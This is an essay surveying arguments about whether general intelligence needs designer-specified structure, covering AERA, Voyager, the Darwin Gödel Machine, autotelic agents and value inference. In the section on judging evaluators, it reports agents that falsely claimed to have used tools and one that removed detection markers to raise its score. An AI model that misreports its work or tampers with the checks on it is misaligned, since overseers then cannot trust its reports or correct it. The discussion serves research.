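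They reply that the designer still defines a learning program's categories implicitly, by choosing the algorithm, the training data and the measure of success. These choices do matter, as the games and rewards behind DiscoRL showed. But "implicitly" is too broad a word here, because a fixed format still allows a great deal of novelty. A camera's designer determines the set of all possible photographs by fixing the number of pixels and the range of colours, and that set includes photographs of machines that nobody has invented yet.

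Roli and his colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, and that the history of its internal organisation plays no part. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model does have such a history, in the connection strengths it gets from training and in the text of its current conversation. The objection seems right, since two models with different training can respond differently to the same question.

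More recent systems can also handle unfamiliar tasks without instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games are small worlds with fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence about how such systems would perform in kitchens or hospitals. But the results show that an algorithm can sometimes work out for itself what the problem is.

The argument concludes that relevance is not algorithmic. Even if the earlier steps were sound, this conclusion would be weaker than it looks, because Jaeger and his colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate relevance realisation and deny only that an algorithm can capture all of it. They compare the conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

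Organisms don't identify everything relevant either. A bacterium can follow rising sugar and find no food at the end, and people overlook important facts every day. Jaeger and his colleagues themselves say that an organism's choices need only be good enough. General intelligence requires a wide range of abilities, so a proof that every algorithm misses something would not rule it out. Legg's theorem shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence, but a predictor can still be very general.

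### Simulation and self-maintenance

The last step of the argument is about how living things sustain themselves. A cell makes enzymes, and those enzymes drive the reactions that supply the cell with energy and materials, including more enzymes. If this cycle stops for good, the cell dies. Biologists call such self-production *autopoiesis*. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that it lets living systems set their own goals and that algorithms cannot do this. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) argues that things matter to organisms because their survival depends on an environment that may not sustain them.

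One objection is that a computer could simulate an organism. Jaeger and his colleagues say that living things are fully compatible with the known laws of physics. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory could approximate the effects of those laws very closely, though simulating a whole animal atom by atom is far beyond any existing machine. A simulation that included the animal's brain and body should also pick out relevant things as the animal does.

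Jaeger and his colleagues answer with a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. The working parts of a living system produce one another, and Rosen argued that no computable model can capture everything such a system might do. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have written a program that models Rosen's diagram of this organisation, but maintain that such a model will always leave out some behaviour.

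That may be true of an exact copy, but a simulation only has to behave like some possible organism. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a real cell, so even two cells that started out identical would soon differ. To answer this objection, Jaeger and his colleagues would need to identify an ability that every approximation lacks, however close, and they have not done so.

Their better reply is that a simulation doesn't maintain itself. A simulated cell makes only simulated enzymes, and somebody else has to keep the computer running. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, makes the related argument that scientists' use of computation to model a brain doesn't establish that the brain literally computes.

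How much this matters depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator gives real answers. Being alive may be more like the storm, but general intelligence, in the sense of the ability to learn and carry out tasks, is more like the calculator, since a robot with a good enough simulated brain could really repair a bicycle. Roli and his colleagues call a similar objection "quite serious", namely that no experiment may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation from a true agent. They reply mainly that their theory explains more about living things, but even if it does, that isn't evidence that the imitation would be less capable.

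Relevance also doesn't seem to require self-maintenance. A loose wheel is relevant to whether a parcel arrives, no matter who wants the parcel. A doctor looks for facts that affect her patient's survival, even though they may not affect her own. Jaeger and his colleagues could say that she cares about the patient only because she is a living thing. But that concerns where her values come from, and it doesn't stop a machine from finding what is relevant to a goal someone else supplied.

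Even if self-maintenance is necessary, people might still be able to build a general intelligence. Bruiger thinks a robot could conceivably assemble and maintain itself, although its parts might not maintain themselves as living cells do. Roli and his colleagues are also open to robots made from living cells. Their argument is against algorithms, so it doesn't rule out every artificial mind.

### Borrowed judgements of relevance

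Defenders of the argument can also say that language models did not solve the problem of relevance themselves, since the people who wrote their training text had already solved it. For example, someone explaining how to open a tin of paint mentions the lid and the screwdriver but not the colour of the ceiling.

This limits what the models' success proves, but people borrow judgements of relevance too. Most children learn from adults, not from experience, that mushrooms can be poisonous. A model that learned from people would still refute position (d) if it could handle a wide enough range of unfamiliar tasks.

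### Why the argument applies to lists

These objections defeat the claim about all algorithms. The claim depends on equating a fixed form of input with a fixed list of categories, and on requiring algorithms to have a completeness that organisms lack. Position (d) could still be true, but it would need a different argument.

A narrower claim about hand-written systems still holds. No designer can list every feature, use and exception that will matter in an open world, so a system that depends on such a list will eventually meet something that isn't on it and have no way to add it. Soar's block-stacking program, which relied on its programmer's concepts, had a mild version of this problem. The problem counts against position (a) if "structure" includes a catalogue of what matters, but not against a hand-written learning rule or a hand-written architecture that can learn new categories.

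## Metacognition and systems that build themselves

A hand-written architecture may be able to learn new categories, but Kristinn Thórisson thinks the architecture itself is too much for people to write. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) distinguishes *constructionist* AI, in which people write each part of a system and connect the parts by hand, from *constructivist* AI, in which they write only a small *seed* and the system builds most of its own structure from experience. The second term alludes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children construct their understanding of the world.

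### The argument from attention and learning

Thórisson's objection comes from his own experience. One of his systems gave Honda's ASIMO robot the skills to play board games with children, and another hosted a radio show and learned to avoid interrupting people. His larger systems had more than 80 modules, which exchanged messages. His argument has three steps:

1. General intelligence needs functions that run through the whole system, such as attention and learning.
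2. Modules that people build by hand cannot integrate tightly enough to support these functions.
3. A generally intelligent system must therefore construct its own architecture.

The first step is plausible, because attention has to affect several parts of a system at once. If a robot hears glass break while laying a table, its cameras should turn towards the noise, its planner should drop the task and its speech module should stop mid-sentence.

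Thórisson supports the second step by pointing out that each module requires data in a particular format and cannot change what it accepts or produces. Some modules, such as speech recognisers, are commercial products that the team cannot alter. Modules also interact in rare and complicated ways that developers struggle to understand. After ten years of improving his methods for this kind of work, he could build systems with millions of lines of code, but he calls the improvement "at best linear".

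These are real problems with large, closed modules, but people can write software that avoids them. Eighty modules form 3,160 pairs, but nobody has to write a rule for each pair if all the modules use one shared mechanism. An operating system can divide processor time among independently written programs because they all go through the same scheduler. Soar learns from impasses in the same way for every task. In a neural network, one hand-written learning rule can adjust every connection. Thórisson himself recommends small, simple parts with a common format, which is a reason to design the parts differently rather than to stop designing them.

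The third step therefore needs another reason. Thórisson assumes that general intelligence is more complex than any hand-written software could be, even with better methods, and he calls this a hypothesis. His evidence is what teams had managed to build by 2009. Like Turing's estimate of how long it would take to program an adult mind, this evidence suggests that design is slow, but not that it is impossible.

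Thórisson later went further in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*. He said that only constructivist methods had a chance of producing general intelligence, and he classed every existing approach as constructionist, including those that don't use symbols. That classification is hard to accept for neural networks, whose hand-written layout and learned connections put them somewhere between his two categories.

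### How AERA builds its models

Thórisson and his colleagues tested the idea by building a system. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, or AERA. An agent built on it, called S1, had to learn how to take part in an interview by watching two people. For the first experiment, its seed contained:

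- commands to move a hand, grab, release and point;
- categories for its input, namely object type, colour, each person's role, and speech;
- a description of what the commands do, for example that grabbing an object links it to the hand;
- a few top-level goals, or *drives*, such as pleasing the interviewer, with a hand-written rule that an interviewer who says "thank you" or asks a new question is pleased.

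AERA stores what it learns as *models*, small pieces of code that each link a cause to an effect. The system can use a model in both directions. If it detects a hand grabbing a block, it uses the model to predict that the block will move with the hand. If its goal is to move the block with the hand, it uses the same model to identify grabbing the block as a way to do so.

New models come from surprises:

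1. A prediction fails, or a goal succeeds when no model had predicted it.
2. AERA searches its record of recent events and sets aside those that its existing models have already used.
3. It treats the remaining events as possible causes, since causes come before effects, and turns them into general patterns by replacing particular values with variables.
4. It adds the resulting models to its memory and checks their predictions from then on.

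Each model has a reliability score:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model whose only prediction was right scores 1/2, while one that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores about 0.89. The added 1 therefore lowers a new model's score more than a well-tested one's. If a model's score falls below a threshold, AERA stops using its predictions but continues to check them, so the score can recover. Below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

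Nivel and colleagues illustrate generalisation with a system whose goal is to catch a bus to Reykjavik University. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates take it there. The system first stores each case separately, then adds a condition that covers any yellow number 19 bus, whatever its plate. A yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere, so it also learns that being yellow isn't enough. It gradually comes to favour the general condition over those that specify a plate.

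AERA controls attention through its scheduler instead of a separate module. The scheduler ranks each small piece of reasoning by multiplying three numbers, which measure how urgent the information is, how likely it is to be true, and how useful the model is for current goals. A piece that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a priority of 0.36, so it runs before one that scores 0.4, 1 and 0.5, which has a priority of 0.20. Ranking every piece this way lets attention affect the whole system, as Thórisson wanted. But people wrote the scheduler and its formulas, so AERA is a counterexample to the claim that hand-built systems can't have system-wide functions like attention.

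AERA also has a basic form of metacognition. It records which models ran, which predictions failed and how far behind schedule it is, and it treats these records as input, just like sights and sounds. It can therefore learn when one of its own models is likely to fail. In principle, it could also learn to manage its workload, for example by using fewer models when short of time. The developers built this higher level of control but did not use it in the interview experiments.

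### What S1 learned from interviews

The two people appeared as figures in a virtual room, with a table of objects between them. In the first experiment, an interviewer asked an interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres. After watching for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, S1 could take either role. It learned to point when saying "there", and to use "it" for an object that someone had already mentioned.

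In the second experiment, S1 watched people talk about recycling objects such as cans, bottles and newspapers. They used a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. After watching for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, it asked and answered questions itself. It also learned to interrupt. When the interviewee deliberately talked for too long, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, so it cut in, although it had never seen anyone take so long over the first questions.

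In *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues report that S1 made no mistakes in about 10 minutes of interaction in the first experiment and 15 in the second. That is impressive for a system that started without any grammar, but the test was narrow. Two of the system's developers played the human roles, and S1 later interacted with the same people. Software filtered the speech recogniser's output to remove any word outside the list of 100. The questions and answers that S1 watched were all correct and consistent, and Nivel and colleagues accept that incorrect language would have raised the observation time well above 20 hours.

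The researchers argue from these results that AERA could handle a vast number of tasks, because its way of representing knowledge isn't specific to interviews. But a representation can be general even if the learning method is too slow or weak for harder tasks. Learning to do interviews about recycling took 480 times as much observation as learning to do them about cubes. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the far greater number of possible sentences, and ordinary conversation has many more. S1 learned only from surprises, so it had difficulty finding hidden causes, and it had no curiosity to make it run its own experiments.

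The project's website, OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, describes AERA as under development, and OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the team has only partially solved many of AERA's engineering problems.

It is also debatable whether AERA builds its own architecture. It writes and deletes models, which are its knowledge and skills, but the part that runs them, called the *executive*, stays the same. Soar also adds rules to a fixed architecture, though its learning starts from impasses instead of surprises. AERA is good evidence that a small seed can develop a useful set of skills, but people designed the mechanism by which it does so.

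### Individuation

Weinbaum and Veitas (2014), in *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, want to leave even less to the designer. S1 started with a hand, senses and some goals, so its designers had already decided where the agent ended and its environment began. Weinbaum and Veitas think this boundary should form during development too. They call the process by which something becomes a distinct individual *individuation*, a term they borrow from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. A baby, for example, has to discover that it can move its hand just by wanting to, but not a rattle.

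In their account, a mind develops unevenly as it makes sense of its interactions. Its development is fairly predictable while its ideas fit together, but when they conflict, it can reorganise itself in more ways and may settle into a new stage that can handle more complexity. They suggest that emotions guide which way the mind reorganises itself in people, and that *value systems* could do the same in a machine. They apply the account to social institutions and swarms as well as to people and robots.

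People change how they see themselves as well as what they know, which Weinbaum and Veitas's account fits and AERA leaves out. But their model is descriptive, and they leave a working system, including the details of its value systems, for later research. Their account doesn't yet predict what any particular machine would do, so it can't be tested as AERA can.

Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that general intelligence has to be understood through development, because intelligent agents do not appear ready-made. A copy of a trained network does, however, appear ready-made. People have to develop, but even they don't start from nothing. Piaget's first stage consists of reflexes, and Weinbaum and Veitas cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that some emotions are "wired from birth".

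### Who controls the learning?

Language models make it easier to test whether a system can manage its own learning, since they already know a lot about learning from human text. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, divide this management into three parts:

- *metacognitive knowledge*: what the agent can do, what a task requires, and which ways of learning are available;
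- *metacognitive planning*: the decision about what to learn next and how to learn it;
- *metacognitive evaluation*: whether the agent is making progress, and whether its way of learning is working.

Metacognition is *intrinsic* to the extent that the agent makes these decisions while it learns, and *extrinsic* to the extent that people or a fixed program make them. People wrote the software in both cases, much as a teacher may show a student how to plan her revision. The planning is still intrinsic if the student then decides for herself what to revise.

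Liu and van der Schaar find that existing self-improving agents rely mostly on fixed loops designed by people. For example, in STaR, a 2022 method for improving a language model's reasoning, the model attempts problems with known answers and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The method has no step for checking whether the model needs more practice at algebra, say, or whether another way of practising would be better.

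Voyager, an agent built on a language model that plays Minecraft, builds its own skills by writing short programs, which it saves and reuses.

| Part | What happens in Voyager | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Keeping track of its skills and judging possible tasks | The agent |
| Planning what to learn | Choosing a task that is new but learnable | The agent |
| Planning how to learn | Using the same cycle of exploring and writing programs for every task | People, in advance |
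| Evaluating progress | Counting new skills and items | The agent, with measures that people chose |
| Evaluating the way of learning | Asking whether the cycle itself should change | Nobody during the run |

Voyager can therefore decide to learn how to make a stone pickaxe before an iron one, but it can't decide that writing programs is a poor way to learn. Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail in two situations. A loop that works for arithmetic may not work for controlling a robot's fingers. And an agent may outgrow its loop, for instance when its ability to solve problems improves faster than its ability to check its solutions.

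Liu and van der Schaar note that Voyager did better than a version that followed an expert's list of tasks. This supports letting an agent choose what to learn, at least in Minecraft. But Voyager doesn't choose how to learn, so the result is little evidence about whether agents should. Liu and van der Schaar accept that their claim needs more systematic studies. They also suggest that people and agents share the decisions, because an agent with complete freedom could get stuck in a loop where it learns nothing, or develop aims that people don't want.

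### Agents that edit their own code

An agent that could rewrite its own program could change how it learns. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also worked on AERA, made an early proposal for such an agent, called the Gödel machine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it could rewrite any part of its own code if it could first prove that the change would be beneficial. Nobody had built one by 2013, and Nivel and colleagues thought the search for proofs would probably take far too much computation. The machine would have to prove that making a change was better than continuing to search for others, and also account for all the rewrites that might follow.

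The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a simple set of tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants.
2. That agent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
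3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
4. If the new agent still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that does little at first may make a later one possible. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark, Polyglot. The agents had made changes such as giving themselves better editing tools and learning to make several attempts and pick the best. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

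The language model inside the agents did not change, so these gains came from the harness, as did the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Here, though, an agent wrote the improvements. The experiment is also based on the assumption that an agent that programs better will be better at improving itself. That is reasonable for a coding agent but less obvious for an agent that has to negotiate or look after a child.

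Later work cast doubt on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

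These problems affect the Darwin Gödel Machine's absolute scores more than its improvement. The faulty tests OpenAI identified make up about 16% of the benchmark, which limits the highest possible score but can't easily explain a rise from 20% to 50%. Any answers the language model had already seen were available to the first agent as well as the last. A better harness might still have helped the model use them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

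AI companies are using AI to do part of the work of improving AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a scale that Anthropic uses for how much of this work AI does, ranging from people writing all the code to agents designing and training their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic states that Claude is not fully autonomous in any subset of it that the company measured.

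That is a fast rise, but the company used its own models for the ratings, and leading work is different from deciding which work is worth doing. According to the survey, "self-improvement" also covers very different things, from a model revising one answer to an open-ended process in which each system builds a better one. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code but not the model that writes it. Claude helps build new models, but people are still involved in the process.

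### Who judges the judge?

If a system uses metacognition to judge how well it learns, it also needs a way to check those judgements. A student may decide that rereading suits her better than taking notes, but she could be wrong. She could ask herself how good she usually is at such decisions, but she could be wrong about that too. If every judgement needs another to check it, she will never finish checking.

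She can stop the regress by taking an exam, because the result depends on what she has learned and not on another of her opinions about it. AERA does something similar when it waits to see whether a prediction comes true. An evaluator doesn't need a better evaluator above it if the environment reveals its mistakes often enough.

But an evaluation helps a system improve itself only if it tests the right things and the system can't tamper with it. Otherwise, the system may raise its score without improving anything else. In experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, some agents reported using a tool, such as one that runs tests, when they had not. The researchers gave the system the task of reducing these false reports, which they detected using markers in the agents' records. One agent got a high score by removing the markers without fixing the problem.

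Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent's initial metacognitive abilities may not remain adequate as it develops. They suggest training these abilities with human feedback at first, then letting the agent compare the results of different ways of learning. Another option is to run many agents in parallel and keep those that improve most. All of these methods need a measure of improvement, and the agent can't choose one by testing which measure leads to the most improvement, because that test already requires a measure.

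The working systems, and the Gödel machine as Schmidhuber proposed it, each stop the regress somewhere:

| System | What it can change | What decides whether a change is good | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERA | Its models | Whether predictions come true and goals succeed | The executive and the drives |
| Voyager | Its skills and its next task | Feedback from the game and a language model | The language model and the learning cycle |
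| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Scores on a benchmark | The language model, the benchmark and the rules for picking agents |
| Gödel machine | Any part of its code | A formal proof | The initial measure of benefit that every proof has to use |

Some of these limits are deliberate. Nivel and colleagues prevent AERA from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because AERA might otherwise remove the constraints its designers imposed. Others are practical, such as the cost of training a new language model for every change to an agent. Future systems could make more of the table's last column changeable, as DiscoRL did for a learning rule, but, as Turing argued, some rules would have to stay fixed.

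The fixed parts don't have to come from a designer, however. A newborn's reflexes are in place before it has learned anything, and nobody designed them. The regress shows that a system that builds itself needs a starting point and some standard of success, but not that a person has to supply them. People did supply both in all three working systems in the table.

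## Taking goals and values from the environment

Some researchers hope that a future system could get its standard of success, in the form of goals and values, from its environment instead of from its designers. This could mean three different things:

- The system generates its own goals.
- The system learns values from others.
- The system does both, although nobody has specified anything about what it should want.

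### Agents that set their own goals

A child who builds a tower of blocks and then tries for a taller one is pursuing a goal she chose herself. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that choose their own goals and learn to achieve them.

In their account, a goal has two parts. One is a compact description, such as a sentence or a list of numbers. The other is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For the goal of moving a cube to a certain spot on a table, the description could be the coordinates of the spot, and the function could return "success" if the cube is within 5 cm of it. The agent then repeats a loop:

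1. It observes the situation and picks a goal.
2. It acts towards the goal and stores what happened.
3. It scores the result with its own achievement function.
4. It uses the scores to improve its behaviour and, in more advanced agents, its goals and its way of picking them.

Such an agent can also learn from failure. If it pushes the cube to the wrong spot, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of how to move the cube there.

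Many possible goals are trivial or impossible, so an agent needs to choose its goals well. *Learning progress*, the change in the agent's success rate, is a better guide than medium difficulty, because some goals of medium difficulty teach the agent nothing. If success depends on a coin toss, for example, the agent will succeed half the time however long it practises.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used learning progress to train a simulated robot arm with two cubes. The arm had four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in the air or on the table, and stacking one cube on the other. The agent tests itself from time to time. Its learning progress (LP) on each kind of goal is its success rate in the latest batch of tests minus its success rate in the batch before. With n kinds of goal, the probability of practising kind i is

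pᵢ = ε/n + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LPₙ|)

Here ε is the share of practice that the agent chooses at random, which lets it check on goals that currently show no progress. Suppose each batch has 20 tests and ε is 0.2:

| Kind of goal | Successes in the earlier batch | Successes in the latest batch | Learning progress | Probability of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 19 | 19 | 0 | 5% |
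| Push | 6 | 14 | 0.40 | 69% |
| Pick and place | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Stack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The agent mostly practises pushing, because it is improving fastest there. It rarely practises reaching, which it has mastered, or stacking, which is still too hard. The vertical bars in the formula mean that a decline counts as much as an improvement. If reaching later fell from 19 successes to 13 while the other rows stayed the same, the probability of practising it would rise from 5% to 35%, so the agent would relearn it.

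Estimates from small batches are noisy. With batches of 20, a goal that depends on a coin toss would show an average change of about 0.13 by luck alone, so it would still get some practice.

In the experiments, the arm learned to reach, then push, then pick and place, and finally stack, although nobody had set that order. When the researchers shifted the perceived position of one cube, the agent needed 43,000 attempts to regain 95% of its earlier performance, while an agent that picked goals at random needed 78,000. The first agent's advantage also grew as the researchers added more impossible goals.

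The agent kept separate records for only four kinds of goal, which wouldn't work if it had thousands. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) solved part of this problem with a small language model that takes a goal as input and predicts its own chance of success. Comparing this prediction with one from an older copy of the predictor gives the learning progress. Goals with similar meanings are represented similarly inside the model, so practising one also updates the predictions for others.

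Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text world where the agent can use water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores, so it can't grow a lion in a scene without water. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved carnivores. Among methods not given expert-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in every category. On goals it had never practised, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. But an agent whose designers had grouped the goals by hand learned faster, because it could dismiss all the impossible ones together.

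These agents choose goals from a set that people defined. A pretrained language model can write its own goals, but it may not do this well. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that had to invent tasks over a long period. It kept repeating tasks, its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of its prompt, and it failed to identify what was worth remembering. The paper attributes these failures to training for single, well-defined tasks, and suggests that training for open-ended exploration could fix them.

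So systems can generate goals in a limited sense. Some agents even learn their own goal descriptions and achievement functions, which can leave less for the designer to do. But Colas and colleagues found in their survey that most approaches predefined one or both, and that learned goals usually stayed within a predefined space, such as possible camera images. One exception, IMAGINE, found patterns in the sentences that described its known goals and recombined them to describe new ones.

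Learning progress is also a value that people specified. It ranks goals only by how fast the agent is improving at them. A household robot that followed it would practise picking the neighbours' locks as readily as cooking if it were improving equally fast at both, so it would need some other value to prefer cooking.

### Inferring values from behaviour

That other value could come from people. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. A program might watch a driver, propose a reward, predict how somebody with that reward would drive, and adjust the reward until the predictions match what the driver does.

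Learning a reward is often more useful than copying the driver, because her preference for avoiding collisions still applies on a different road, where her exact steering movements would not help. A program that has learned her goal may also achieve it better than she can.

To predict behaviour from a reward, the program needs an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1, she chooses tea with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. An observer who sees her choose tea 73% of the time can infer that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee.

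This works if her mistakes are random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If someone wants to save money but overspends every month, the program would infer that she prefers spending.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could work out a person's rewards and her irrationality together. They call whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, including all her biases, a *planner*. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

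Suppose she always has tea at breakfast and always walks home from work. Three very different explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea and for walking | Reward for coffee and for the bus | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Has tea and walks |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Has tea and walks |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits | Has tea and walks |

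An assistant that accepted the first explanation would make her tea, one that accepted the second would make her coffee, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to make either. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner. Whatever the assistant does, its loss relative to the best it could have done is at least half the largest possible loss under some possible reward function.

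The rational explanation implies that she wants everything she does. If she leaves her umbrella on the bus, then by that account she wanted to lose it. A reasonable explanation would be that she wanted to keep it and forgot it.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem, even though it gets around the no-free-lunch theorem. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or program length.

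A short program can work out a person's behaviour from a full account of her rewards and how she plans, including her biases. Her behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than any account that explains it. A few extra instructions can also turn a description of her behaviour into each explanation in the table: she wants whatever she does, she wants the opposite of whatever she does, or she would do the same things no matter what she wanted. All three are therefore nearly as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

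The reasonable explanation is longer because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how strongly each bias affects her. Suppose her behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, each of the three explanations in the table takes 1,020, and the reasonable one takes 1,300. A rule that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, as AIXI does for environments, would give each of the three 2²⁸⁰ times the weight of the reasonable one.

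The reasonable explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. It reverses all her rewards and the way she responds to them, which leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions. So simplicity can't even establish whether she likes or dislikes losing umbrellas.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the necessary steps briefly. Somebody could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is very short, but would have to know that explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the others, partly because judgements of rationality differ between cultures and change when the same person thinks again. The conjecture seems likely, since an account of somebody's mistakes contains information that a list of her actions doesn't.

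"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that a system needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. It argues that people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's mistakes. A designer could write the assumptions in, or evolution could supply them, but the system can't learn them just by watching what people do.

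Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answering is also behaviour. Someone who always acted against her own interests might also report the opposite of them when asked. To rely on people's answers, the observer has to assume that they are usually sincere and know themselves fairly well.

A language model can also pick up many human normative assumptions by imitating human writing. For example, writers are far more likely to say that a woman forgot her umbrella than that she wanted to lose it, and a model can learn to predict such judgements without working out anyone's hidden rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out. But somebody still has to decide that the model should treat those judgements as correct, including when people disagree.

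A system can therefore learn values from others only if it starts with suitable assumptions or learns to imitate people who have those assumptions. Even then, it may learn what people value without sharing their values, just as a burglar may know exactly which possessions matter most to a family.

### A few fixed drives

If a system needs some values to begin with, its designer could supply a few and let the rest develop. Thórisson wants machines to construct most of their own structure, but he assumes that a designer provides their top-level drives, just as evolution gave animals drives to survive and reproduce. The machine then develops its own subgoals. Providing the top-level drives helps to ensure that the machine serves the purpose people built it for.

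Child development suggests how a few drives could grow into many goals. A toddler wants to explore but also to stay near her parents. If a smile from across the room comes to reassure her almost as much as being held, she can do both. She may then start to seek approval for its own sake, which may lead her years later to work for good marks. This story is plausible but leaves open how much of the change comes from the original drives and how much from imitation and teaching.

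*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* proposes that a system's specified "core directives" shape its knowledge as well as its goals, so that two systems with identical experience but different directives would organise what they learned differently. For example, a robot that gathers food might group mushrooms with berries, while one that prevents forest fires might group dry mushrooms with dead leaves. If so, the initial directives would be more important than their number suggests, but the paper reports no working system that could confirm this.

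In *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, Prudkov (2025) tries to explain intelligence without basing it on innate drives. He argues that innate goals are too rigid to explain the variety of human actions, and that building goals separately from the means of achieving them leaves too many possible means to search. In his theory, the mind constructs a goal and a means together, in whatever way is easiest to construct. He illustrates this with a simulated agent that wanders around a field of objects. The objects pull it in several directions at once and trap it, but it can escape by changing its structure.

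But somebody also has to specify the standard "construct whatever costs least." It concerns the cost of forming a plan, not the state of the world, so it can't by itself make food more attractive than stones. In Prudkov's example, a hungry woman thinks of some grocery shops and the routes to them. Shops come to mind because she is hungry, and hunger is an innate drive.

Weinbaum and Veitas's theory of individuation leaves more open than the other proposals, but it still relies on value systems whose details they left for later work. All of these proposals need a seed. The regress that self-improving systems face applies here too, because a system needs some value before it can choose between values. It could choose at random, but then something else, such as selection, would have to determine which choices last.

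This counts against the claim that a system can develop goals and values with nothing specified. It does not show that the seed must be large, that a person must write it, or that whoever writes it can predict what will develop from it.

### What language models seem to prefer

Language models show how little we may be able to tell about a system from its initial design. They are trained to predict the next word, and later on ratings of their answers. Neither stage gives them a full list of values, yet the trained models make consistent choices about many things.

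In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions. They asked each question several times and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. They then looked for numbers, called *utilities*, that would explain the choices:

probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

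Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average utility of 1, and σ² is 0.5 for both, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as standard decision theory recommends.

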